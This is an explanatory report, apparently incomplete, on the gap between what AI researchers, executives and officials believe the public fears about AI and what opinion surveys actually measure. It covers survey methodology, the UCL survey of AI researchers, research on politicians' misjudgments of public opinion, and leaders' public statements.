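# What experts think the public fears about AI, and what surveys show

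## What is compared and how it is measured

Surveys of public opinion about artificial intelligence (AI) go back more than a decade. Researchers at Purdue University and elsewhere built AI SHARE, a database of about 1,800 questions from 218 of these studies between 2014 and 2023. The people who study, build and regulate AI have their own beliefs about what the public fears, and these may affect what they research, sell or legislate. For example, the academic paper *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) states that most people worry about concrete matters such as losing their jobs, and that existential risk (the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently ends human control of the future) is not a prominent concern for them.

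Many people claim to know what the public fears about AI, but few studies have asked them for a numerical estimate and compared it with a poll. Social scientists call a belief about what other people believe a second-order belief. They have measured politicians' second-order beliefs on climate policy and other issues, and often found large errors, but they have done much less of this work on AI. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and listed the effect of such beliefs on AI governance among the things it would be useful to find out.

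### Three gaps

People in this debate tend to conflate three comparisons. The perception gap is the difference between what experts think the public believes and what the public says it believes. The opinion gap is the difference between experts' own views and the public's. The agenda gap is the difference between what institutions act on and what the public ranks highest.

An invented example shows why it matters which one a study has measured. A polling firm asks a random sample of adults to name their main fear about AI. Of these adults, 10% name killer robots and 45% name the loss of jobs. The firm then asks a group of AI researchers to guess what share of the adults named killer robots, and their average guess is 60%. The perception error is the guess minus the measured share:

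60 − 10 = +50 percentage points

The plus sign means that the researchers overestimated this fear. The calculation doesn't include their own fears. Suppose the firm also asks the researchers what they fear, and 10% name killer robots and 45% name jobs. Their fears then match the public's exactly, but their estimate of how many people fear killer robots is still off by 50 points. The table compares this case with two other invented ones, all for the killer-robot answer.

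| Invented case | Researchers' own answer | Researchers' guess about the public | Public's answer | Opinion gap | Perception error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same fears, wrong guess | 10% | 60% | 10% | 0 | +50 |
| Different fears, right guess | 60% | 10% | 10% | +50 | 0 |
| Different fears, wrong guess | 60% | 60% | 10% | +50 | +50 |

In the bottom row, the researchers wrongly assume that the public shares their fear. Psychologists call this tendency false consensus, and the political scientist Alexander Furnas, a guest on a Niskanen Center podcast, found it among American officials, lobbyists and media figures. A survey that asks researchers and the public only for their own views would show the same 50-point opinion gap in the bottom row and the row above it, even though the researchers in the upper row judge the public's views perfectly.

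Most comparisons of experts and the public on AI cover only the two groups' own views, and the terminology can be confusing. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* uses "perception gap" for differences between the groups' own views, which this report calls an opinion gap. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI*, a set of parallel surveys of 1,100 local Canadian politicians and 5,510 of their constituents, likewise compares how each group thinks AI will affect firms, consumers and workers. It is good evidence that politicians and citizens reason differently, but it does not show whether the politicians know this.

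Average errors can also mislead. Suppose a survey finds that 10% of the public holds a particular fear. If half the researchers guess 0% and half guess 20%, their average error is zero, although every guess is off by ten points. A careful study therefore also reports the average size of the errors, ignoring whether each guess was too high or too low, which here is ten points.

The agenda gap is harder to measure, because budgets and laws can't be compared directly with percentages of survey respondents. If the government in the invented example puts most of its AI effort into a treaty against killer robots, the main fear of one adult in ten, its ministers may have believed the 60% figure. They may also have known the true figure and acted because military advisers persuaded them that the danger was grave, whether or not voters thought about it. Inferring a perception gap from an agenda gap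 therefore requires evidence of what the ministers believed about the public and some reason to think that this belief influenced them. A perception gap doesn't necessarily produce an agenda gap either, since ministers who badly misjudge voters can still pass a law that voters happen to want.

### Samples and margins of error

A perception error is only as accurate as the poll used to calculate it. The safest kind of poll uses a probability sample, in which every member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of selection. The alternative is an opt-in panel, whose members sign up to take surveys. The pollster sets quotas by age, sex and so on, or weights the answers afterwards, to make the group resemble the country. Most academic studies of what the public thinks about AI do not use probability samples. Among the 112 AI opinion studies in AI SHARE for which Dreksler and colleagues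 could compare sampling methods, 18% used probability samples, 39% used online samples with quotas or adjustments, and 43% used online samples with neither.

Pollsters express the luck of the draw as a margin of error. For a share *p* in a random sample of *n* people, at the usual 95% confidence level, it is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With 1,000 people and a share of 50%, the margin of error is 0.031, or about three percentage points either way. The 95% means that if the pollster repeated the poll many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true share. For the 10% who named killer robots in the invented poll, the margin with 1,000 people is about 1.9 points. Chance could therefore explain an error of two points, but not one of 50. Figures for subgroups such as young women or rural Republicans have wider margins because they are based on fewer people.

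Actual margins of error are usually larger than the basic formula gives. Gallup (2026) surveyed 1,200 American adults by dialling random telephone numbers in July 2026 and reported a margin of four points, compared with 2.8 from the formula. Gallup's figure accounts for the precision lost by weighting the sample to match the population.

The margin-of-error formula also assumes random selection, and people quote its result for samples that were not randomly selected. In February 2026 the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for public oversight of AI, surveyed 3,969 likely voters in eight states through web panels. It weighted the answers and reported a margin of 2.1 points in *New Polling*. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, gives a margin of 2.9 points for a September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults from a probability panel. The AP-NORC Center, a joint venture of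 the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago, ran that poll. The institute's smaller margin does not make its poll more reliable. People who join web panels may be more at ease with technology than their neighbours, which seems likely enough to worry about in a survey on AI. If they are, a sample of 40,000 would have the same bias as a sample of 4,000.

Very small shares of respondents call for extra caution. Dreksler and colleagues cite a finding by Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, that 4% to 7% of respondents from opt-in sources give bogus answers, which lean towards the positive option. If 5% of such a sample agrees with an unusual fear about AI, the result may therefore come entirely from careless answers.

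### Closed and open questions

A closed question offers a fixed list of answers. AP-NORC, for example, asked respondents to rate how important various goals should be in the government's approach to AI. An open question lets people answer in their own words, and staff then sort the answers into categories. In its best-known open question, Gallup asks Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. Gallup has also asked about 1,000 people in each of 107 countries much the same question, and Americans' answers were most often about politics (Axios, *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's*, 2026).

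Closed questions make it easy to compare groups and years, but they also raise the subject with people who may not have thought about it for months. Open questions come closer to measuring salience, meaning how readily an issue comes to mind and how much it matters to people compared with other issues, but much depends on how the pollster sorts the answers into categories. Gallup's published list for July 2026 has no category for AI. The nearest is "Advancement of computers/technology", and Gallup might well count the answer "AI is taking our jobs" under unemployment.

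People also answer questions on which they have no opinion. Dreksler and colleagues mention a 2022 British poll in which 12% of respondents claimed to know at least a fair amount about a politician Ipsos had made up. A "don't know" option lets people without an opinion say so, but only 11% of the questions in AI SHARE have one. Experiments on AI questions have found that small changes in wording can also shift the results.

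Polls can still be used to score experts' guesses, but the guess and the poll must concern the same question. For example, a poll finding that few people *name killer robots first* doesn't show that a researcher guessed wrong about how many people *worry about* them.

### Concern and priority

Of these distinctions, the one between being concerned about a risk and ranking it first probably causes the most confusion. In AP-NORC's September 2026 poll, 64% of American adults said that AI was developing too fast. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), the Associated Press story on the poll, reports that about eight in ten said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control. When Gallup asked in July for the country's most important problem, 28% named the government or poor leadership, 12% immigration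 and 11% the cost of living. Advancing technology was marked with an asterisk, which conventionally means less than 0.5%. Its highest monthly figure from January to July was 1%, in April.

Both results can be true of the same people. One person can rate ten different goals extremely important, while an open question about the most important problem requires a choice. (Gallup does accept more than one answer, but its July figures add up to 133%, so few people can have named more than two or three problems.) The way answers are sorted into categories does not explain AI's low position either. Only 1% named unemployment or jobs in July, so even if all of them had AI in mind, the combined share would stay under 2%. Some worries about AI may be counted under the economy in general, but it is hard to believe that they would raise AI's share much.

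Health care has the same pattern. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans in May to rate a list of national problems, the cost of health care was among those they most often called very big. In Gallup's open question that month, 2% named health care. A low share in an open question is evidence of how an issue ranks against others, but weak evidence of how much it concerns people.

Ratings cannot show how people rank their fears about AI either. AP-NORC found that about eight in ten people wanted the government to prioritize human control of AI, and about as many wanted it to prioritize protecting workers. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, called job loss, including his own, his "No. 1 concern". Someone else who gave the same two ratings might worry more about losing human control of AI, and the poll would not record the difference.

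Measured fear of job loss also depends on whether people are thinking of jobs in general or their own. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites a British survey of May 2023 in which 64% of adults expected robotics and AI to destroy more jobs than they created, while 14% were worried about their own current job. An expert who says that "the public fears losing its job to AI" could be roughly right by the first figure and badly wrong by the second.

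All these polls record what people think at the moment they are asked. A deliberative poll surveys a random sample twice, before and after its members read balanced briefings and discuss the issue. The second survey adds evidence of what people would think if they had the time and information to consider it. Those answers describe a better-informed public than the one that exists, so they are the wrong measure for judging an expert's guess about what people fear today.

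### Which experts

"Experts" can mean AI researchers, the staff and leaders of AI companies, or policymakers, and a finding about one group does not carry over to the others. Pew Research Center surveyed AI experts in the United States in 2024. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), a more recent comparison of the public with people who work on AI, describes Pew's sample as more than 1,000 people who had published on AI. Of the experts who worked for private companies, 63% expected AI's effect on the country to be positive, compared with 55% of those at colleges and universities. This difference is modest and concerns the experts' own views, not their beliefs about the public, but it appears even among people who publish in the same field.

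Survey researchers often sample people who have published papers, partly because their names are easy to find. The people who decide what the largest AI companies release are few and much harder to reach. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) surveyed AI researchers and the public about machine consciousness. Because its sample of researchers was more general, it calls for studies of those who develop the most capable, or "frontier", systems. Other projects have not attempted a representative sample of experts. Imagining the Digital Future's *Comparing general public views with expert opinions* compares a nationally representative survey of American adults with what the centre calls a "non-scientific" canvassing of experts around the world. The canvassing results describe only the experts who replied, while the survey results estimate the views of American adults within a margin of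 error.

The groups may also misjudge the public in different ways because they hear from different people. A legislator hears from constituents who write letters, a company's staff hear from users, and an academic may hear mostly from other academics and the press. Their mistakes would also have different effects. An official's mistake could end up in a law, and a company employee's in the instructions that govern how a chatbot answers millions of people. Pooling the groups hides these differences. Suppose a survey covers 900 academics who overestimate some public fear by 10 points and 100 officials who overestimate it by 50. The pooled error is 14 points, which is close to the academics' error but far below the officials'.

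## Surveys that ask researchers and politicians about the public

A team at University College London (UCL) ran the largest survey to ask AI researchers about the public as well as about AI. In June and July 2024, the team collected 4,260 usable responses from people who had published papers on AI. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and the main results. The team's first report on the same data, *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025), includes findings on the role researchers want the public to have.

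### Who answered

The team started from 43,325 papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024 in the AI categories of a large online preprint archive. These papers had 165,226 different authors. The team picked 99,516 of them at random, sent each an invitation and two reminders, and offered no payment. Of those invited, 7,595 started the survey and 5,318 finished it. The team kept the 4,260 completed surveys from respondents who had ticked "yes" on the consent form.

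O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, counting everyone who started the survey. The rate falls to 5.3% if only people who finished are counted, and the analysis uses responses from 4.3% of those invited. The basic formula gives a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points for 4,260 people, but this means little here because the other 96% did not stay away at random. O'Donovan and colleagues expect some self-selection, though it is hard to tell how it would skew answers about the public. A researcher who thinks the public should have no role in AI research might ignore the invitation, or might respond in order to say so.

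Of the respondents, 77% worked at universities or research organisations and the rest in industry or government. Most were men (81%), and 71% had PhDs. They worked in 92 countries, most often the United States (25%), the United Kingdom (11%) and China (8%). The questionnaire was available only in English. The results are therefore mainly evidence about academics and reveal very little about the few people who run the largest AI companies.

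### Three statements about the public

O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL asked respondents how far they agreed that the public worries too much about the risks of AI, that most people do not understand the potential risks, and that computer scientists are best placed to understand them. Researchers in companies were more likely than the others to agree that the public worries too much. Responses to the other two statements did not differ significantly between companies, universities and the public sector.

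The company result seems more likely to reflect researchers' own views of AI than an overestimate of how frightened people are. Pew Research Center found company experts somewhat more positive about AI than academics. The question can't settle this, because "worry too much" combines a belief about how much people worry with a judgment of how much worry the risks deserve. Suppose that 60% of adults worry about AI and that two researchers both know this. The one at a company thinks AI is fairly safe and agrees that people worry too much, while the one at a university thinks AI is dangerous and disagrees, though neither has misjudged how much the public worries.

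The statement about understanding is ambiguous in another way. Researchers can agree that the public does not understand the risks of AI whether they think people are needlessly scared or far too relaxed.

The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation nevertheless concludes that researchers "tend to have a 'deficit model' of the public". Social scientists use this term for the assumption that people distrust a technology because they do not understand it, and that better information would reduce their distrust. Researchers can agree that most people don't understand AI's risks without assuming that this causes distrust or that information would reduce it.

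The centre also found that researchers want the public involved "downstream, not upstream", meaning they would rather have people discuss how to use AI systems than help decide which systems to develop. The public seems to want a say, at least on deployment. Think Digital Partners' *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (2025) describes a British poll in which 52% wanted the government to consult the public before bringing AI into public services, while one in five would leave the decision to experts. A researcher who opposes public involvement in development could still support consultation before a council buys an AI tool, since that is fairly far downstream.

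The centre also lists responsibility as a point of disagreement. Two thirds of the researchers agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' effects. In the Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), a British survey from which the UCL team borrowed some questions, the most common answer to who should ensure that AI is used safely was an independent regulator, chosen by 41%. Among 18-to-24-year-olds, 43% chose the companies that develop AI, compared with 17% of people over 55.

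### What worries the researchers

The UCL team also asked an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three categories for each answer. These are some of the results.

| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| The public's understanding of AI | 5.4% |
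| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Experts' own understanding of AI | 1.6% |
| Lack of public involvement | 0.1% |

About 200 researchers said, unprompted, that their biggest worry is other people's misunderstanding of AI. Fewer than a third as many worried about whether experts understand it, and only a handful named the lack of public involvement. Some of the answers include claims about what other people believe, which a poll could check. One respondent, whose answer the team filed under hype, complained that people treat AI as evil in itself, "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie".

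O'Donovan and colleagues emphasise the low figure for existential risk and contrast it with the attention the subject gets in the media and in policy. The figure depends on how answers were sorted into categories. Four neighbouring categories (alignment and control, the development of advanced AI, unspecified worries about safety, and human disempowerment) come to another 8.6%. Adding existential risk would bring the total to 12%, more than any single worry in the table, if no answer was counted in more than one of the five categories. The 12% is an upper limit, since some of those answers concern ordinary systems making bad decisions. Ananya Karanam, the team's main coder, also points out that the 3% figure understates how common worries about control and alignment were, and that the share naming existential risk was about the same in universities and companies.

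The question also asked for one worry. A researcher who wrote "misinformation" may still think that extinction is a serious possibility.

### The researchers beside the British public

To compare researchers with the public, the UCL team reused questions from a 2023 poll by the Office for National Statistics (ONS), the UK's national statistics agency. In one question, respondents picked from a list of ways AI could harm people's lives. Researchers and the public chose the same top three: disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. Among researchers, 77% picked misinformation, 65% data use and 59% cybercrime, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025). Santa Cruz Works' *AI's Promise and Peril*, a short summary of a *Nature* news report, shows the public ranking data use first, at 71%, and misinformation second, at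 68%. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, and the researchers' was less social interaction.

Researchers and the public agreed much less about benefits. Among researchers, 87% thought AI's benefits equal or outweigh its risks, compared with 57% of the public, while 9% of researchers and 28% of the public thought the risks were greater. 36% of the public did not believe AI could have any positive effect on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of researchers.

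These are opinion gaps, and they leave open whether the researchers know where the public stands. The similar lists of harms are still awkward for anyone who thinks that public fears come from science fiction. O'Donovan and colleagues had expected researchers' opinions to differ markedly from the public's, so the overlap went against their own hypothesis, which makes it a bit more believable. (Some of it may come from the format. Two groups who choose from the same short list will tend to look alike.)

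Some apparent gaps between researchers and the public may only reflect how many people answered "don't know". In the UCL survey, 47% of academic researchers said companies should need a creator's explicit permission to train AI on text or images, against 37% of the British public in a separate 2023 poll. But 25% of the public answered "don't know", compared with 5% of the researchers. Among people who gave an opinion, about half in each group wanted explicit permission.

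O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that the samples don't match well, because their survey was global and the public polls were British. They compared the roughly 400 UK-based researchers with the rest and found no substantial differences on any major issue. That eases the concern about geography, but the public polls also came a year earlier, and researchers and the public may understand "use of data without consent" quite differently.

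The survey's age is probably a bigger problem by now. Tech Brew noted in April 2025 that the researchers answered before reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step, had arrived. Researchers have since watched AI take over much of the programming at the leading companies, and it would be surprising if only 7% still named jobs.

### Is the deficit model right?

The best case for the deficit model starts from how little many people know about AI, since it's hard to have well-founded fears about a use of AI that one has never heard of. In an older British survey, *'Scary Robots'*, 42% of respondents gave a plausible definition of AI, and 25% thought it meant robots. The study's conference version, *Scary Robots*, quotes a 2018 House of Lords report that called many hopes and fears about AI "out of kilter with reality". Chatbots have made AI familiar since then, but knowledge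 is still patchy. Communications of the ACM's *What Do You Think About AI?* describes a British survey of 3,513 adults in which 61% had heard of large language models, the technology behind chatbots, while 18% knew that AI could be used to decide who is eligible for welfare benefits.

Dreksler and colleagues conclude from their review that people who understand more about AI are often more optimistic about it. The Royal Institution's *What do the UK public really think about science?*, which draws on a long-running British survey of attitudes to science, reports that for most technologies people who feel better informed are more positive. A researcher who has seen this pattern with other technologies has a decent reason to expect it with AI. An engineer can also know things about how a system fails that a layperson doesn't, and some of that knowledge is presumably relevant to assessing risk.

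None of this establishes the causal claim. People who already like technology read more about it, so enthusiasm may produce knowledge as much as the other way round. Dreksler and colleagues add that people who understand AI better can also be more worried about particular risks or uses, which is not what a simple deficit model predicts. According to the Royal Institution, AI also breaks the usual pattern. Many British adults say that they feel relatively informed about it, yet 33% believe that its benefits outweigh the risks and 36% believe the reverse. (Feeling informed isn't the same as being informed, so a determined defender of the deficit model could reply that these people are mistaken about their own knowledge.)

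Familiarity doesn't seem to guarantee approval either. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* reports on another British survey. In it, Jack Stilgoe, who was also on the UCL team, argues that companies often assume the people most familiar with a technology will like it most, and that the survey contradicts this. Scholars in this field have long criticised the deficit model, and O'Donovan and colleagues treat it as a known error before they present any results, so their label for AI researchers is not neutral.

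Roshni Modhvadia of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, told Communications of the ACM that people hold nuanced views about AI that do not depend on technical knowledge. A person need not know how a neural network works to object to a company using her photographs, or to want a human to hear her appeal when a computer refuses her a benefit. In the Alan Turing Institute's survey, 59% said that clear procedures for such appeals would make them more comfortable with AI, and 62% said the same of laws and regulations. Teaching people about machine learning would also not give them control over AI's development, which respondents to *Scary Robots* felt they lacked. Some attributed this lack of control to the power of companies or government.

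The deficit model is probably right about some fears and wrong about others. Someone who believes that today's chatbots secretly control the electricity grid would worry less if she learned that they don't, but someone who expects her employer to replace her with software may already understand the situation well. Experiments are needed to find out whether information lowers fear in general, and deliberative polls come closest to answering that question.

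### Politicians' guesses on other issues

Political scientists have asked for numerical estimates of public opinion on other issues, which the UCL survey did not do for AI. Broockman and Skovron surveyed candidates for American state legislatures in October 2014 for *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018). About one in five replied. Of these 1,803 people, 685 already held office. The researchers asked each candidate what percentage of people in their district would agree with each of several policy statements. They then compared the guesses with a 2014 survey of 56,200 Americans that used almost identically worded statements.

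| Policy | Politicians' average guess | Constituents who agreed | Perception error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background checks for all gun sales | 48% | 84% | −36 |
| Ban on assault rifles | 39% | 57% | −18 |
| Abortion always legal | 46% | 55% | −9 |
| Legal status for working illegal immigrants without felonies | 37% | 46% | −9 |
| Same-sex marriage | 50% | 57% | −7 |
| Religious exemptions from covering birth control | 47% | 44% | +4 |
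| Police may question suspected illegal immigrants | 50% | 38% | +12 |

(The errors come from the unrounded figures.) Politicians underestimated support for all five liberal policies and overestimated it for both conservative ones. Republicans made larger errors, but Democrats also overestimated how conservative their constituents were. The pattern held among sitting legislators, among candidates in close races, and when Broockman and Skovron counted only the opinions of people who vote. They found a similar slant in a 2012 survey. Politicians in more liberal districts gave more liberal estimates, but the estimates were too conservative nearly everywhere.

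Part of the 36-point error on background checks may arise because people who are unsure of a percentage tend to guess near the middle of the scale, which is far below the true figure of 84%. This tendency can't explain the error on assault rifles, where the average guess fell on the wrong side of 50%.

Legislators' advisers make similar mistakes. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2018) surveyed senior congressional staff and found that they systematically misjudged constituents' opinions. *Beliefs about Climate Beliefs* (Mildenberger and Tingley, 2017) analysed a climate question from an August 2016 survey of about 100 congressional staffers. The staffers underestimated how many Americans wanted the government to regulate carbon dioxide as a pollutant, both those who wanted this themselves and those who did not.

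Furnas and LaPira (2024), in *The people think what I think*, extended this research to people who influence policy without standing for election, such as civil servants, lobbyists and journalists. Their definition, quoted in Society Today's *Egocentrism in Politics*, also includes scientists and business figures who routinely deal with government in their work. That would include some AI researchers and company staff, so of all these studies this one comes closest to covering the people who matter for AI policy. According to the summary in *A Comment on "The People Think What I Think"* by Baldwin, Becker and colleagues (2024), people who strongly supported a policy overestimated public support for it by about ten points, and those who strongly opposed it underestimated support by about ten points.

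Political scientists in Norway recently asked local politicians, civil servants in central government and ordinary citizens whether most Norwegians agreed or disagreed with a weekly meat-free day in canteens to cut greenhouse gas emissions. About 52% of citizens supported the idea, but 61% of citizens, 74% of local politicians and 55% of civil servants thought that most people were against it. The researchers conclude that both politicians and civil servants underestimate support more than citizens do. For civil servants, this is true only after statistical adjustment for characteristics such as education, place of residence and political views. In the raw figures, they were the least likely of the three groups to misjudge the majority view. The mistake was also understandable, because the majority in favour was so small that chance could nearly account for it.

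### Why the guesses go wrong

False consensus is the best-supported explanation. In the psychologists' account that Mildenberger and Tingley describe, people guess what others believe by starting from their own beliefs and adjusting for the ways they think others differ from them. They tend to stop adjusting at the first answer that seems plausible, so their guesses stay too close to their own views.

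In Mildenberger and Tingley's 2015 data, 64% of Americans expected their country to keep its side of a 2014 climate agreement with China. Those who expected this guessed, on average, that 59% of Americans agreed with them, while those who didn't guessed that only 40% of Americans expected it. A survey of 1,054 scholars of international relations showed the same tendency to guess that others share one's own view, so professional expertise in a subject doesn't remove it. The Norwegian results also fit, since politicians were the group most opposed to the meat-free day and civil servants the group most in favour.

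False consensus cannot fully explain these errors, because it does not explain why Democratic politicians thought their voters were more conservative than they were. Broockman and Skovron suspect that politicians judge public opinion by the people they hear from. In 2008 Republican citizens were 39% more likely than Democrats to say that they had contacted their member of the US House of Representatives, and Republicans were especially likely to contact politicians from their own party. Some of this contact was strategic. One conservative group wrote in a memo that it had aimed to "pack the hall" at its own representative's public meeting, and it recommended that similar groups make their representatives feel that a majority opposed President Obama's programme.

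Interest groups may have a similar effect. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues found that staff who relied more on conservative and business groups for policy information had more skewed ideas of what constituents wanted. This correlation is hard to interpret, because a staffer who agrees with business groups is likely both to read their briefings and to assume that voters agree too. Furnas and LaPira tested whether people who trust only their own side's news sources show more false consensus. In the Niskanen Center's *Elites Misperceive the Public*, Furnas says that they did not.

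Later studies have supported the conservative slant less than false consensus. Furnas and LaPira found less evidence of the slant among unelected elites, and a 2024 comparison of German politicians and citizens found no general slant, although the politicians' guesses on climate protection leaned to the right. These findings are consistent with Broockman and Skovron's explanation that the slant came from who was contacting politicians at the time. They expected that protests from the left could shrink or even reverse it.

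### Nobody has asked for a number on AI

No published study appears to have asked officials or AI company staff to estimate what share of the public holds a particular fear about AI, and then checked their answers against a poll. Pew Research Center did ask AI experts how often they think Americans use AI, but that question is about behaviour rather than fear. Surveys of American local officials and state legislators record mainly what the officials themselves expect from AI and which rules they would support. The survey of local Canadian politicians and their constituents likewise recorded mainly the respondents' own views, in this case about AI's economic effects.

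Research on other issues suggests that such a study would probably find errors. Broockman and Skovron could ask only about issues that the public survey also covered, most of which were well known and had fairly stable public opinion. They therefore expected politicians to estimate opinion accurately, but the average errors still ranged from 4 to 36 points. Opinion on AI is newer, and legislators have had less practice at judging it. But the size of an error on gun control can't be used to predict the size of an error on AI, and the direction may differ too.

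False consensus might work differently among AI researchers, who could instead exaggerate how far the public's fears are from their own. A researcher who says that the public worries too much already sees a difference between the public and herself, and the deficit model encourages her to see ordinary people as unlike her. People seem to rely less on their own views when they guess about a group they consider different. Mildenberger and Tingley found signs of this among Americans, whose own beliefs affected their guesses about opinion in China less than their guesses about other Americans. The two lists in the UCL comparison of harms were so similar that AI researchers have some room to exaggerate the difference.

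Caution about percentages would also cause errors, because people who avoid extreme guesses will overestimate rare fears. If 3% of the public names extinction as its main fear about AI, a researcher who has no idea and guesses 20% has overestimated it by 17 points. To tell this error apart from a real misjudgment of the public, a study would need to include common fears as well as rare ones. Such a study need not be expensive. Broockman and Skovron took their measure of public opinion from a survey that was already running, and a researcher could do the same with any of the large polls on AI by asking officials and company staff to guess the results.

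## What executives, ministers and campaigners have said about public fears

Nobody has asked company leaders or ministers to estimate how many people hold a particular fear about AI, so the main evidence of their beliefs is what they say. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here*, published in May 2026, reports that negative opinion of AI had surprised executives at several leading AI companies. Axios does not name them or say when it spoke to them. It does name Rahul Vohra, whose company sells an AI email assistant. Vohra replied "We don't really see that" when told about AI's poor polling.

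These executives' surprise implies that they had overestimated how favourably the public viewed AI overall, but it doesn't show which fears they had missed. Other leaders were well aware of the hostility. Several AI chief executives told Axios for *AI CEOs are scaring America*, also from 2026, that they were privately nervous about a movement to ban AI.

When leaders and campaigners explain public fear, or say what would change it, they often rely on one of four assumptions that partly conflict. A fifth explanation is that people distrust companies and governments.

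### Fear comes from science fiction and warnings of doom

Jensen Huang, who runs the AI chipmaker Nvidia, said on a podcast in January 2026 that "very well-respected people" had done a lot of damage with a "doomer narrative", which he also called a "science fiction narrative". He thought the critics were winning, according to *Tech leaders are all in on AI. The public, not so much*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Star. In July he dismissed predictions of human extinction, and of the loss of half of American jobs, as "complete nonsense". He said the greater danger was scaring workers and companies away from AI, according to Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026).

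David Sacks, a venture capitalist, made similar arguments while he was President Trump's adviser on AI. In August 2025, he called fears of malevolent AI misguided and fears of job loss overhyped (Fortune, 2025). That November he blamed American distrust of AI on "propaganda money". He was drawing on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who traced more than $1 billion of spending on existential risk to a small circle of donors (Roytburg, 2025). By 2026 he was also blaming the chief executives of AI companies, who he said were "scaring the bejeezus out of the public".

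Sacks's main evidence was a comparison of countries. *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'* (Bove, 2026) reports that he cited a survey at Davos in January 2026 in which 83% of people in China saw AI as more beneficial than harmful, against 39% in the United States. China and the United States differ in so many ways that this gap is weak evidence about the effect of donors' money. The survey question also didn't cover the reasons for people's pessimism, so an American who expects to lose her job and has never heard of existential risk would count towards Sacks's case.

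Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism (the charitable movement most of these donors belong to), told Roytburg that most people's fears "are not the ones the billionaires talk about". He listed cheating, bias and job loss. Like Sacks's claim, this is a belief about what other people fear, and polls can check it just as easily.

If Huang and Sacks are right, people who have heard more warnings of doom should be more afraid of AI than otherwise similar people, and their fears should resemble the warnings. The cleanest test would be to show a warning to a random half of a sample and compare the two halves, with separate tests for extinction and jobs, which Huang and Sacks do not separate. A finding that Americans mostly fear for their jobs would be evidence against the idea that their fears come from science fiction. Those fears could still come from warnings like that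 of Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who has said that AI could eliminate a large share of white-collar jobs.

Slashdot quotes Huang as saying that "90% of the messaging" on AI is about the end of the world. That figure could be checked by counting, and it seems very high. He was more careful elsewhere in the same podcast. TechSpot notes that he thought it "too simplistic" to dismiss either the optimists or the pessimists entirely.

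### Fear reflects ignorance and fades with use

This assumption resembles the deficit model, but attributes fear to a lack of experience with AI rather than a lack of information. Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, gave a clear example in June 2025, after a meeting with technology companies. He said that most people approach AI "with trepidation", but once they start using it, "it turns to exhilaration". Computing's *UK workers must embrace AI or risk falling behind, warns Technology Secretary* reports that he thought two and a half hours of training could close the skills gap between older and younger workers.

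Kyle's reason was that AI is "a lot more straightforward than people realise". This suggests he meant the nervousness people feel about a tool they expect to be difficult. An accountant who tries a chatbot may lose that nervousness within an hour but become more worried about her job after seeing how well the chatbot does her work. Computing objected that worry about jobs was hardly irrational when companies kept announcing cuts they attributed to AI.

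An earlier remark by Kyle is harder to classify. In January 2025, when he presented the government's AI plan to the House of Commons, Victoria Collins, a Liberal Democrat, asked how the government would maintain public confidence. Kyle answered that too often in the past "a fearful public have failed to fully grasp the potential for innovation". On its own, this reads as blaming the public. But Hansard (2025), the official record of debates, shows that he went straight on to promise safety "from the outset", saying that people who do not feel safe will not explore what AI can do for them. So he seems to have seen fear partly as a failure of understanding and partly as a reasonable response to a lack of protection. The Alan Turing Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute took the remark in the second sense, and their report on a later wave of their British survey quotes it as a warning of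 what could happen if the government neglects public trust.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in an August 2026 essay quoted in Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) that every great technical advance had brought "fear that people will be left behind", and that each time more people had ended up sharing in prosperity. Many people do express that fear, but an average over generations is little comfort to a 55-year-old call-centre worker. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, draws the opposite lesson from more recent history. He said in The Atlantic's *The AI Backlash Could Get Very Ugly* (2026) that many Americans doubt they will be among AI's winners because of what technology has done over the past 20 years.

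A poll showing that AI users are less afraid than non-users would not establish whether using AI reduces fear, since people who fear AI are presumably less likely to use it. To test this, researchers would have to follow the same people from before they start using AI, or give access and training to a random half of a group. They would also need to ask about several fears, because use could reduce one and increase another.

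### People do not respond to existential risk

Many people who warned about AI in 2023 hoped that the public would listen. That March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. In *Why They're Worried*, a paper for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signatories why they had signed. They emailed 143 people, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 of the contributors.

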